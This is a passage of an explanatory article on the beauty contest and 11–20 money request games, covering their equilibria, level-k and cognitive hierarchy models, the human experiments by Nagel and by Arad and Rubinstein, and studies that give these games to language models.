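# The 11–20 money request game and the beauty contest game as tests of strategic reasoning in people and AI systems

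## What are the two games, and what is a level of reasoning?

The beauty contest game and the 11–20 money request game come from experimental economics. In each, a player chooses a number, and the best choice depends on the numbers the other players choose. Economists use the games to estimate how far a player reasons about other players' reasoning. Researchers now also give the games to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compare their answers with game theory's predictions and with people's choices.

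### The rules

In the beauty contest game, every member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the others' picks. Whoever comes closest to two thirds of the group's average wins a fixed prize, and the rest get nothing. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people. The prize was 20 German marks (about $13) a round, and players who tied split it. She also tried one half and four thirds in place of two thirds.

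The beauty contest game takes its name from a comparison John Maynard Keynes made in 1936. He likened the stock market to a newspaper competition in which people guess which faces others will find the most beautiful (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*). Keynes's competitors want to match average opinion exactly, which corresponds to a fraction of 1. Nagel points out that such a game cannot separate a player who thinks one step ahead from a player who thinks three. With a fraction below 1, each further step of thought lowers the guess, so the two players guess differently.

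The 11–20 game has only two players. Each requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels, so a request of 17 pays 17 shekels, or 37 if the other player asked for 18. Arad and Rubinstein designed the game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012). They gave it to economics students in Tel Aviv on paper forms, then paired the students at random.

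Anyone who has not met the games before should write down a number for each now, since the analysis spoils both.

### Best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a player is anyone who makes a choice in a game, and a payoff is what a player ends up with, such as 37 shekels or the 20 marks. Choices are simultaneous when no player learns the others' choices in time to react to them. Two students who fill in their 11–20 forms an hour apart still choose simultaneously, as long as neither sees the other's form.

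A best response is the choice that pays most given what a player expects the others to do. In the 11–20 game, the best response to a request of 20 is 19, which pays 39. The beauty contest game can have several best responses, because the player closest to the target wins the same prize whether or not they hit it exactly. For example, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives language models a comprehension question in which a single opponent picks 20. Every whole number from 0 to 19 is a correct answer, because two thirds of the average of two players' numbers is always closer to the lower one.

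One strategy dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the beauty contest game, 66.7 dominates everything above it, because even if everyone picked 100 the target would be only 66.7. A player who trusts the others to see this can rule out everything above 44.4. If he also trusts them to take that second step, he can rule out everything above 29.6, and so on towards 0. The 11–20 game has no dominated strategy, because each number from 11 to 19 is the best response to the number just above it, and 20 is the best response to 11, since nobody may request 10.

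A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the beauty contest game with a fraction below 1, the only one is for everybody to pick 0. Nagel's proof takes a few lines. Suppose that somebody picks a positive number, and look at whoever picks the highest. Two thirds of the average must lie below that number, so this player could improve his chances by going lower. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, everybody picking 1 is an equilibrium too.)

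Fixed numbers never settle down like this in the 11–20 game. If one player requests 19 and the other 18, the first would rather have requested 17, the second would then prefer 16, and once somebody reaches 11 the other does best to go back up to 20. The equilibrium therefore has to use a mixed strategy, one that picks among several actions with fixed probabilities. In the symmetric equilibrium that Arad and Rubinstein give, both players use these odds:

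| Request | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A request of 17 brings 17 shekels for certain and a 15 percent chance of 20 more, for an average of 20. Every other request in the table also averages 20, while 14 averages only 19 and lower requests bring less, so neither player can gain by changing their odds.

### Levels of reasoning

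Equilibrium requires each player to predict the others' choices correctly. Someone playing one of these games for the first time has little basis for such a prediction, and Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that people's first responses often depart from equilibrium in systematic ways. The level-k model still assumes that players choose the best response to their beliefs about others, but it doesn't require those beliefs to be accurate. Arad and Rubinstein trace the model to Nagel's experiment and to two papers by the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994) and *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995). In the 1995 paper, Stahl and Wilson proposed five types of player for small games with three options for each player. The types differ in what they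 believe about other players and in how well they choose the best response to those beliefs.

A level-0 player does not reason about others at all. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on up. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write this as

a(k) = BR(a(k−1)),

where a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR stands for "best response to". The recursion needs a starting value, a(0), which the theorist has to supply from outside. This is the level-0 anchor.

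Nagel put the anchor of the beauty contest game at 50, which is both the average guess of a player who chooses at random and a number that stands out. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k. In the 11–20 game the anchor is 20, the highest request and the natural one for a player who does not want to think about the opponent. A level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player 18 and a level-3 player 17.

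The beauty contest figures rest on two simplifications. First, they ignore that a player's own guess counts towards the average. In a group of eleven where the other ten average 50, the number that hits the target exactly is 32.3 rather than 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to correct for this. The larger problem is that a guess can win without hitting the target. If ten opponents all wrote exactly 50, every whole number from 13 to 49 would win against them. Kader and Lee therefore use the term "best guess" for the number that aims at the target itself, and only this convention lets a researcher match one level to one number. The 11–20 game needs no such convention, because only one exact number earns the bonus.

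Guesses in the beauty contest game shrink towards 0 as the level of reasoning rises, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes the equilibrium of 0 as the limit of infinite depth. Requests in the 11–20 game instead fall to 11 at level 9 and return to 20 at level 10, so a request of 20 alone doesn't show whether a player is at level 0 or level 10.

Camerer and colleagues changed one assumption. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes k steps of thinking does not suppose that everyone else takes exactly k−1. He expects a mixture of all the lower types. The model assumes that the number of steps across the population follows a Poisson distribution,

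f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. The k-step player knows how common the lower types are relative to one another, but he leaves out everybody who thinks as hard as he does or harder. Camerer and colleagues defend this omission by pointing to limited working memory and to evidence that people are overconfident about their relative skill. His belief about the share of h-step players is therefore

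g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)).

In the beauty contest game, he guesses two thirds of the average that this mixture implies. With τ = 1.5, which Camerer and colleagues suggest as a reasonable default across many games, a two-step player believes that 40 percent of the others are at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. He expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, well above the 22.2 of the level-k model.

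| Level or step | Beauty contest, level-k | Beauty contest, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | 11–20, level-k | 11–20, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5, step 0 requests 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 17 | 18 |

The last entry in the table is correct, even though it repeats the two-step player's choice of 18. A three-step player in the 11–20 game thinks that 41 percent of opponents request 19 and 31 percent request 18. Undercutting the first group by requesting 18 earns him an average of 26.3 shekels, while undercutting the second by requesting 17 earns 23.2, so he requests 18.

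Researchers infer a player's strategic depth, the number of steps of reasoning about others that the player took, from the number the player chose. The inferred level depends on the model. A guess of 22 is level 2 in the level-k model, but in the cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5, guesses flatten out at about 22.3, so no level quite reaches 22. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models in a single formula, with a parameter for how much weight a player gives to types far below his own. At one extreme, he considers only the type just below him, as in the level-k model. At the other, he considers all the lower types in their true proportions, as in the cognitive hierarchy model.

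### How a language model takes part

To have a language model play, the researcher sends it a text input, called a prompt, containing the rules and a request for a number, then takes the number from the model's written reply. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, used Arad and Rubinstein's published wording of the 11–20 game.

Kader and Lee wrote longer prompts, which told the model to act as a human decision maker and put its final answer in square brackets. They replaced shekels with points. They also added worked examples because the models did better on comprehension questions with them. Some models had trouble with the best response to 11, so the 11–20 prompt states that choosing 20 against 11 earns 20 points. It also states that choosing 13 against 14 earns 33 points. This second example comes close to demonstrating the first step of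 the reasoning that the game is supposed to detect, and the Tel Aviv students had no such example on their forms.

A model may give a different number each time it is asked, so researchers repeat the question in many runs, each a fresh session in which the model has no access to its earlier answers. They then compare the share of runs that produced each number with the share of people who chose it. Gao and colleagues collected 1,000 runs from each of eight models between February and April 2024. Kader and Lee collected 100 runs per model and compared them with a laboratory experiment with 100 subjects.

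How much a model's replies vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls randomness. A model builds its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece from possible continuations that each have a probability. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely continuations, and a high one spreads them out. Gao and colleagues used 0.5 as their standard setting and got roughly the same results at 1. Kader and Lee also used 0.5 as standard and found little effect on measured depth at 0.25 and 0.75. Zhang and Sarkar ran their four 2026 models at 0.2.

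A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Adding "think step by step" to a standard model's prompt also asks for these steps, but the model hasn't been trained to make good use of them. Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which they describe as the first reasoning model.

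Most of these tests last one round, and the only data are the numbers the players choose. Some researchers let models play against one another. Kader and Lee also ran ten rounds of the beauty contest game in groups of eleven copies of the same model. After each round, they told every copy the average, the target and whether it had won.

Researchers have several reasons for giving models games that economists built for people. One is to measure strategic ability. Kader and Lee point out that when AI agents trade or negotiate, users of a weaker system may lose out to users of a stronger one, and Zhang and Sarkar add that a model that reasons more deeply than people could exploit them. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the beauty contest game to examine how models of different sizes act on beliefs about others. Another reason is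 to find out whether models can serve as surrogates for human subjects in research. The startup Synthetic Users already sells simulated consumer reactions to new products, and a model that reasons more deeply than people is as unsuitable for that job as one that reasons less deeply. The games may also reveal unreliable behaviour. Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game partly because it is so simple. They argue that if a model does not behave like a person even there, its behaviour in more complicated settings is a serious concern.

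## What does the beauty contest game measure, and how do people play it?

How low a player guesses in the beauty contest game depends on how far he can follow the reasoning towards 0, and on how far he expects the others to follow it. These two influences can't be told apart from a single guess. Economists have tried to separate them in several experiments since 1995.

### From Keynes to the laboratory

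In Keynes's contest, competitors had to pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. Guessing which faces most people like isn't enough to win, since the others are making the same guess. *The beauty of the contest* quotes Keynes's description of the next stage, which he called the third degree, where people try to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

A game with numbers and a fraction, which Keynes's competition lacked, had appeared in the French puzzle magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* by 1981, as the economist Alvin Roth recounts in *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game* (2009), drawing on research by Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank. Almost 15,000 readers had entered a competition in the magazine, and 4,078 tied for first place. The chief editor, Alain Ledoux, sent the winners new puzzles. To avoid another tie, he ended by asking for a whole number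 between 1 and 1,000,000,000, and the number closest to two thirds of the average would win. The average was about 134.8 million and the target about 89.9 million, which corresponds to 9 on a scale of 0 to 100. First-time players in experiments usually guess much higher. Bühren and Frank point out that Ledoux's readers had all solved one round of puzzles already and knew that everybody else had too.

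Economists learned about Ledoux by chance. He was one of more than 6,000 chess players who entered an online contest that Bühren and Frank describe in *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest*. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* names him as the game's forgotten inventor.

Hervé Moulin used the game as an example in a 1986 book on game theory, and *Inspired and inspiring* (Nagel, Bühren and Frank, 2017) describes him as central to its initial inspiration. Nagel learned of the game in a class where Roger Guesnerie had his students play it as a demonstration. She called it a guessing game, but it became known as the beauty contest, after Keynes's analogy. Roth considers the analogy imperfect. Keynes's competition corresponds to a fraction of 1, where any number that everybody picks is an equilibrium, so perfectly rational players would find the game as hard as anybody else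 does.

### Two ways down to 0

In iterated elimination, a player rules out everything above 66.7, then everything above 44.4, and so on, so that after k cuts nothing above 100 × (2/3)^k remains. The first cut requires only that the player is rational, and each further cut requires one more layer of trust in the others' reasoning. The upper limit falls below 1 after twelve cuts but reaches 0 only after infinitely many. Game theorists call the assumption that justifies infinitely many cuts common knowledge of rationality.

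The level-k model also multiplies by two thirds at each step, but from 50, and it produces one definite guess per level:

| Steps | Ceiling after elimination | Level-k guess | Distance to the next level's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

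Elimination narrows the choice to a single guess only once it is complete. After two rounds, a player can still choose any number from 0 to 44.4. If players guessed the highest remaining number, their guesses would cluster at 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, whereas level-k players' guesses would cluster at 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. Nagel chose two thirds partly because it separates these patterns. With one half, both methods produce 50, 25 and 12.5, so researchers can't distinguish them from the data.

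### A player's own guess, and the case of two players

How far a player's own guess moves the target depends on the size of the group. Suppose that there are n players, that the other n − 1 guess m on average, and that the fraction is p. A guess of x hits the target exactly if

x = p × ((n − 1)m + x) / n,

and solving for x gives

x = m × p(n − 1) / (n − p).

For 11 players and a fraction of two thirds, the multiplier is 6.67/10.33, or 0.645. It is 0.654 in Nagel's largest groups, which had 18 players, and almost exactly two thirds in a contest with thousands of entrants. In a group of three it is only 0.571, so the exact best response when the others average 50 is 28.6 instead of 33.3.

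With two players, a player can hit the target exactly by choosing half the other's number, but any lower number wins, however high both numbers are. Call the two numbers a and b, with a the lower. Their average, (a + b)/2, is halfway between them. The target is two thirds of that, (a + b)/3, so it is below the halfway point and closer to a. For example, if one player picks 80 and the other 90, the target is 56.7 and 80 wins. Since 0 beats every positive number and ties with another 0, it is weakly dominant. The same argument holds for any fraction below 1.

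With three players, guessing 0 does not always win. If the guesses are 0, 20 and 40, the target is 13.3 and the player who guessed 20 wins. A rational player therefore has to predict what the others will do when there are three or more players, but not when there are two.

### Nagel's first and later rounds

Nagel had 67 subjects play in four sessions with a fraction of two thirds. Their first guesses averaged 36.7, and the session medians lay between 28 and 35. Nobody picked 0, and ten percent picked a number above 67, even though two thirds of the average can never be that high.

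Nagel looked for levels of reasoning by drawing a band around each level-k guess, from 30 to 37 for level 1 and from 20 to 25 for level 2. Almost half of the guesses fell into these two bands, compared with about 14 percent expected from random whole numbers. No more than 10 percent of guesses were at level 3 or beyond. She concluded that most subjects started their reasoning from 50 rather than 100. Her sessions with a fraction of four thirds support this. No number is dominated in that version, so a player has nothing to eliminate, yet the median first guess of the 51 subjects was 66, just under four thirds of 50.

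Given what players chose in the two-thirds sessions, the best guess was about 25, which is within the level-2 band. About a quarter of the guesses fell in that band, and the players who made them did better than anyone who reasoned all the way to 0 would have.

Each group then played three more rounds. After every round, Nagel wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard. In 163 of 201 cases, subjects guessed lower than they had the round before, and by the fourth round the session medians had fallen to between 3 and 10. Nagel's analysis doesn't support the conclusion that the groups were learning to reason more deeply, because after the first round the obvious starting point is the last average instead of 50. In one session the first average was 37.7. Two steps down from there is 16.8, and the median guess in the second round was 17. The second average was 20.2. Two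 steps down from there is 9.0, and the next median was 9. A guess of 9 would be at about level 4 if measured from 50. Across the two-thirds sessions, two steps below the last average was the most common choice in every later round, with 31, 46 and 48 percent of guesses.

Nagel proposed a simpler account of the change. A player whose guess was too high relative to the previous round's average guesses lower relative to the latest average in the next round, and a player whose guess was too low does the opposite. This doesn't require reasoning about how others reason. In the sessions with fractions below 1, an average of 73 percent of adjustments after a loss fitted this rule. Falling guesses in the repeated games that Kader and Lee ran with language models likewise need not mean deeper reasoning.

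### Newspaper readers

Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared three contests run for newspaper and magazine readers. Readers had one to two weeks to respond and could win larger prizes than students in a laboratory, who have only a few minutes. The *Financial Times* offered two business-class tickets to New York or Chicago, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* offered 100,000 pesetas (about $800), and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* offered 1,000 marks (about $600).

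| Publication | Permitted numbers | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | whole numbers, 0 to 100 | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 1 to 100 | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum* | 0 to 100 | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

All three averages are well below the 36.7 of Nagel's students. The most popular numbers were 33, 22 and the equilibrium (0 or 1, depending on the rules). Many readers chose the equilibrium, which none of Nagel's students did in the first round. The contests don't show what caused the difference, because readers had more time and more to win, chose whether to enter, and could discuss the problem with others, and some of them colluded.

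Small differences in presentation may also have mattered. The *Financial Times* explained the rules with an example in which the winning number was 20, and it received far fewer entries above 50 than the other two. Nagel and colleagues suspect that the example pulled guesses down, although it may also have taught readers how the game works. The *Financial Times* also required an explanation with every entry, because its lawyer wanted evidence that the contest was a test of skill rather than illegal gambling. Having to explain a choice can make people think harder. But in *Expansión*, where comments were optional, entries with a comment averaged 25.2 and those without one averaged 25.5.

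The comments show why a guess is hard to interpret: many readers who worked out the equilibrium chose another number. The journal version of *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002) analyses the comments, and a later paper by Brit Grosskopf and Nagel summarises the result. Almost half of the readers who commented argued that 0 was the equilibrium. Of these, 80 percent picked something else because they expected some of the others not to choose 0. Most of that 80 percent chose a number below 10.

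### Doubts about others, or a failure to see the answer?

Nagel's students might also have found the equilibrium, doubted that the others would play it, and guessed 25 or 33 for that reason. The two-player game tests this explanation, because doubts about the opponent give a player no reason to avoid 0. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008) introduced this game to experiments in *The two-person beauty contest*. Both students and economists at conferences chose numbers significantly above 0 when they first played it.

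In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?* (2007), the same pair studied what it takes to learn the answer. They recruited first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory, and 132 of them played the two-player game ten times with a fixed partner. In the first round, only 13 chose 0, and more than a fifth chose numbers above 50.

Players' later choices depended on the feedback they received. One group learned their partner's number after each round, a second learned only whether they had won, and a third learned nothing. By the tenth round, 73.5 percent of the first group chose 0, compared with 26 percent of the second and 25 percent of the third. Even in the first group, players seemed to be imitating their partners more than working out why the lower number wins. A player who understood that would have gone straight to 0, but players who lost usually lowered their next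 number only partway, most often to one still above the number that had just beaten them.

The students then played a game with everyone in their session, 10 to 18 people. Most of those who had received full feedback raised their guesses, which makes sense if they now understood the two-player game but had doubts about the larger group. But another 36 students, who played in the large group first, also raised their guesses when they switched to two players, which doubts about others can't explain. Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that most players start with a number that stands out and respond to it, rather than looking for dominant or dominated choices.

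This conclusion fits first-year students better than the newspaper readers who wrote about equilibria. The two groups can make the same guess for different reasons, and the mix of player types varies between populations.

### People playing against language models

If guesses depend on beliefs about opponents, the same person should guess differently when the opponents change. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested this with 72 students in April 2024. Each student played a three-player contest, with a fraction of two thirds and a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude.

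The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average. The share who chose 0 was 4.2 percent against students and 15.3 percent against the chatbots, which accounts for much of the difference in averages.

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the eleven students who chose 0 against the chatbots why they did so. Six expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0 or to know similar tasks. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. All three players would also share the prize if they all picked 25, so these four students seem to have seen 0 as the natural number to coordinate on. Their choice matches the equilibrium, but the reason they gave doesn't involve depth of reasoning.

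The students' expectations were wrong: when Barak and Costa-Gomes asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, both answered 50. Any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50, so the students who chose 0 won the prize anyway. The experiment therefore measures what people believed about chatbots in early 2024 much more than how well they could predict the chatbots' answers.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Every student faced the chatbots after the human opponents, so some may have understood the game better by then. In one session, students played the human version of this contest first, before any practice. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant, while the rise in guesses of zero, from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, becomes borderline significant. The instructions also described the chatbots as "advanced",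 which may have suggested a low guess. Barak and Costa-Gomes add that the shift came mainly from students with high strategic ability, but they report the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another, so this part of the result is weaker.

Most of the students could do the arithmetic. When Barak and Costa-Gomes showed them all their opponents' numbers in a nine-player version and let them use a calculator, 59 of the 72 found the best response. But only 16 chose 0 in at least one of two two-player games. Most did not notice that with two players, they could find a best response without knowing the other player's number.

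### Weaknesses as a measure of depth

Converting guesses into levels is unreliable, especially when the guesses are low. The guesses for levels 4, 5 and 6 are 9.9, 6.6 and 4.4, and from level 7 on, neighbouring levels are less than 1 apart. If a player rounds a guess or likes the number 5, the result can change by a level or more. Group size also complicates the conversion. In a group of three, a level-2 player who accounts for their own guess at each step arrives at 16.3, which is closer to the standard figure for level 3.

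Players can also arrive at a low guess in several ways. Among the thousands of newspaper entries, Nagel and colleagues found no comment from anyone who had stopped at exactly four steps. A guess of 7 is therefore more likely to come from a reader who saw that the equilibrium was 0 and guessed a little higher than from one who took five steps down from 50. Grosskopf and Nagel point out more generally that a player who can think only three steps ahead looks the same as a fully rational player who expects the others to think two steps ahead.

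Other players may just remember that "the answer is 0" and make the guess that implies the deepest reasoning without working through any steps. Teachers often use the game in economics courses, which is why Grosskopf and Nagel admitted only first-year students and recruited from different campuses for different sessions. Five of Barak and Costa-Gomes's 72 students had already seen the game or something like it, even though the recruiters avoided the economics department.

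Finally, Arad and Rubinstein object that the best guess depends too much on what a player believes others will choose. The standard figures assume that a level-2 player is certain that everyone else is at level 1, so he guesses 22.2. If he instead expects one in five of the others to choose 0 and the rest to choose 33.3, the average he expects falls to 26.7 and his guess to 17.8. That is closer to level 3 than to level 2, although he has reasoned no further. If he expects that fifth to choose 50 instead of 0, he guesses 24.4.

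A few odd choices can make even a good prediction miss, because the target depends on the average. In the last round of one of Nagel's sessions with a fraction of one half, the median guess was 0.57, but some subjects' high guesses raised the average to 13. The target was therefore 6.5, more than ten times the median guess.

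## What does the 11–20 game measure, and does a choice reveal how far a player reasoned?

In the beauty contest game, a player's best guess changes with even small changes in what he expects others to guess, so his guess is a poor guide to how many steps of reasoning he took. Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game to avoid this problem and several others. They wanted each request to correspond to one level of reasoning, and people to have little reason to choose in any other way. Economists have since changed the spacing of the numbers, their order, the size of the bonus and the opponents. Their results suggest that players can make the same request after quite different amounts of reasoning.

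### Six design features

Arad and Rubinstein list six features that make the game suitable for studying level-k reasoning. They compare it with the beauty contest game and with two older games, the centipede game and the traveler's dilemma. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to let the game continue. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each receive the amount they request, between $180 and $300, and whoever requests less also gets $5 from the other.

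The 11–20 game has an obvious starting point, 20, which is also a sensible request for somebody who dislikes risk. In many other games, researchers have to assume a level-0 starting point that the players may not share. Arad and Rubinstein give the example of a hide-and-seek game, where the economists Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri had inferred from a statistical fit that many players were at level 3 or 4. Stefan Penczynski later studied the arguments players gave for their choices in this game and found that they had no common starting point and that few went more than two steps from their own.

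The best response is easy to work out because a player only has to subtract one from the number he expects the other player to choose. He doesn't need to multiply an average by two thirds or correct for the effect of his own number, as he would in the beauty contest game. The best response is less obvious only when he expects the other player to choose 11.

The level-1 request hardly depends on what level 0 does. If a level-0 player picks one of the ten numbers at random instead of requesting 20, a level-1 player still requests 19. That request earns an average of 19 + 20 × 0.1 = 21 shekels, while 18 and 20 each earn an average of 20. In the beauty contest game, by contrast, raising the average level-0 guess from 50 to 60 raises the level-1 guess from 33.3 to 40.

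Higher-level players also have some room for doubt, which the beauty contest game doesn't allow. A level-2 player requests 18 because he expects the other player to request 19. Let q be the probability he gives to 19. In the worst case for him, the other player requests 20 whenever she doesn't request 19. Requesting 18 then earns him 18 + 20q on average, and requesting 19 earns 19 + 20(1 − q), so 18 is better whenever q is above 52.5 percent. For a level-3 player, the same calculation gives a threshold of 55 percent.

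In the 11–20 game, undercutting the other player also costs him nothing. In the traveler's dilemma it costs him $5, so a kind player might hold back, and a researcher would mistake that kindness for shallow reasoning.

Finally, the best response is almost explicit in the rules of the 11–20 game, and players have few other ways to choose. No number is dominated, and no pair of fixed numbers forms an equilibrium that a player could spot and aim for. The centipede game and the beauty contest game both have such an equilibrium, and both lend themselves to eliminating bad options one by one. Arad and Rubinstein could think of only two alternatives to level-k reasoning in their game: choosing at random, and guessing the other player's number arbitrarily and responding to that. In one experiment with the traveler's dilemma, by contrast, only 30 percent of players' explanations mentioned undercutting.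 In that game, any number lower than the other player's earns the $5, so a player who thinks the other will probably request $300 may request $298 to be safe, which looks like two steps of reasoning.

In a 2010 working paper, Arad and Rubinstein listed five features, leaving out the margin for doubt. They argued that because the game removes the usual obstacles to level-k reasoning, the levels found in it are an "upper bound" on the levels the same population would reach in other games played once. For instance, they predicted that no other game with similar students and stakes would put significantly more than 32 percent of players at level 3. The published article keeps this idea only as speculation and adds that chess masters, for example, might reason further than students.

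All six features concern how people reason. The game was not designed to resist memorisation by AI systems, and none of the features would stop a player who had read about the experiment from repeating its results.

### Where the equilibrium odds come from

In *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) derive the equilibrium from the condition that a player randomizes among several requests only if they all pay the same on average, since the player would drop any request that paid less.

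A request of 20 always pays exactly 20 shekels, because nobody can request 21. Any lower request r pays r for certain, plus 20 more if the opponent requests r + 1. Its average payoff is

r + 20 × P(r + 1),

where P(r + 1) is the probability that the opponent requests r + 1.

The mix has to include 20. If nobody ever requested 20, the highest request that anyone did make could never win the bonus, and the player who made it would do better by switching to 20. Every request in the mix therefore has to pay 20 on average, which requires

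P(r + 1) = (20 − r) / 20.

Working down from 19 gives the probabilities one at a time:

| For this request to average 20 | the opponent must request | with probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 18 | 19 | 10% | 15% |
| 17 | 18 | 15% | 30% |
| 16 | 17 | 20% | 50% |
| 15 | 16 | 25% | 75% |
| 14 | 15 | 30% | 105% |

The last row is impossible because it would bring the total probability above 100 percent. The lowest request in the mix is therefore 15, with the remaining 25 percent. A request of 14 earns an average of 14 + 20 × 0.25 = 19 shekels, one less than each request in the mix earns on average. A request of 13 or lower earns only the amount requested, since nobody requests the number above it.

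The mix can't end any earlier either. If it ended at 16, players would have to request 16 the remaining 50 percent of the time. A request of 15 would then average 25 shekels, so everybody would want to switch to it.

In equilibrium, half of all requests are 15 or 16, which the level-k model assigns to levels 5 and 4. But the equilibrium doesn't require anyone to take four or five steps down from 20. These numbers are common because the probability of each request has to make up for what a player gives up by requesting the number just below it instead of 20, and that amount grows as the requests fall.

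### What the Tel Aviv students chose

Arad and Rubinstein ran the experiment in six undergraduate economics classes, with students who had not studied game theory. Each student was randomly given a form for one of three versions of the game, and 108 students received the basic version. Only after everyone had chosen were the students told to explain their choice on the back of the form.

The table gives the results of all three versions in percent. Rounding keeps some columns from adding up to exactly 100.

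| Request | Equilibrium (basic and cycle) | Basic version, 108 students | Cycle version, 72 students | Equilibrium (costless) | Costless version, 53 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| 19 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 15 | 40 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 22 | 15 | 21 |
| 17 | 20 | 32 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 16 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
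| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the basic version, 74 percent of the students requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45 percent in equilibrium. Only 7 percent requested 15 or 16, compared with 50 percent in equilibrium. The share who requested 20 almost exactly matched the equilibrium, but this looks like a coincidence since the other shares are so far off.

The written explanations are the best evidence that these requests came from level-k reasoning. A research assistant who had no other part in the study sorted the explanations into categories he chose himself. Almost all students who requested 17, 18 or 19 described counting down from 20, though the share was somewhat lower, at 77 percent, among those who requested 17. One student requested 18, reasoning that many people would expect the majority to ask for 20 and would therefore ask for 19.

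A fifth of the students requested 16 or less, and many of them described their choice as a guess. Only one student explained a request of 16 as four steps of reasoning, and nobody explained a request from 11 to 15 as five to nine steps. Six students noticed that the reasoning eventually leads from 11 back to 20. Arad and Rubinstein therefore claim only that requests from 17 to 20 reveal a level of reasoning, and they treat most of the lower requests as noise.

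Arad and Rubinstein also estimated the share of each type statistically. In their preferred model, an estimated 32 percent of students choose at random. Among the other players, 5 percent are at level 0, 13 percent at level 1, 39 percent at level 2 and 43 percent at level 3. Level 3 therefore accounts for about 29 percent of all students (0.43 × 0.68), so the random type is larger than any single level. When they added level 4 to the model, its estimated share was 5 percent, and a statistical test did not justify keeping levels 4 and 5.

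The cognitive hierarchy model fits the same choices best when players take an average of 2.36 steps. A three-step player then requests 17, as does anyone who takes more steps, so a request of 17 no longer identifies a single level. None of the students' explanations clearly described this kind of reasoning. But Arad and Rubinstein note that a student who thinks most people will request 19 may also expect a few requests of 20 and not bother to mention them.

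### Two variants: a more attractive 20 and free steps

The students may have stopped at three steps because 20 wasn't a prominent enough starting point. Arad and Rubinstein tested this with the cycle version, in which a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus if the other player requests 11. The equilibrium stays the same, because nobody requests 11 in it. Only 1 percent of students requested 11, so the new rule raised the average payoff from requesting 20 by just 0.2 shekels or so.

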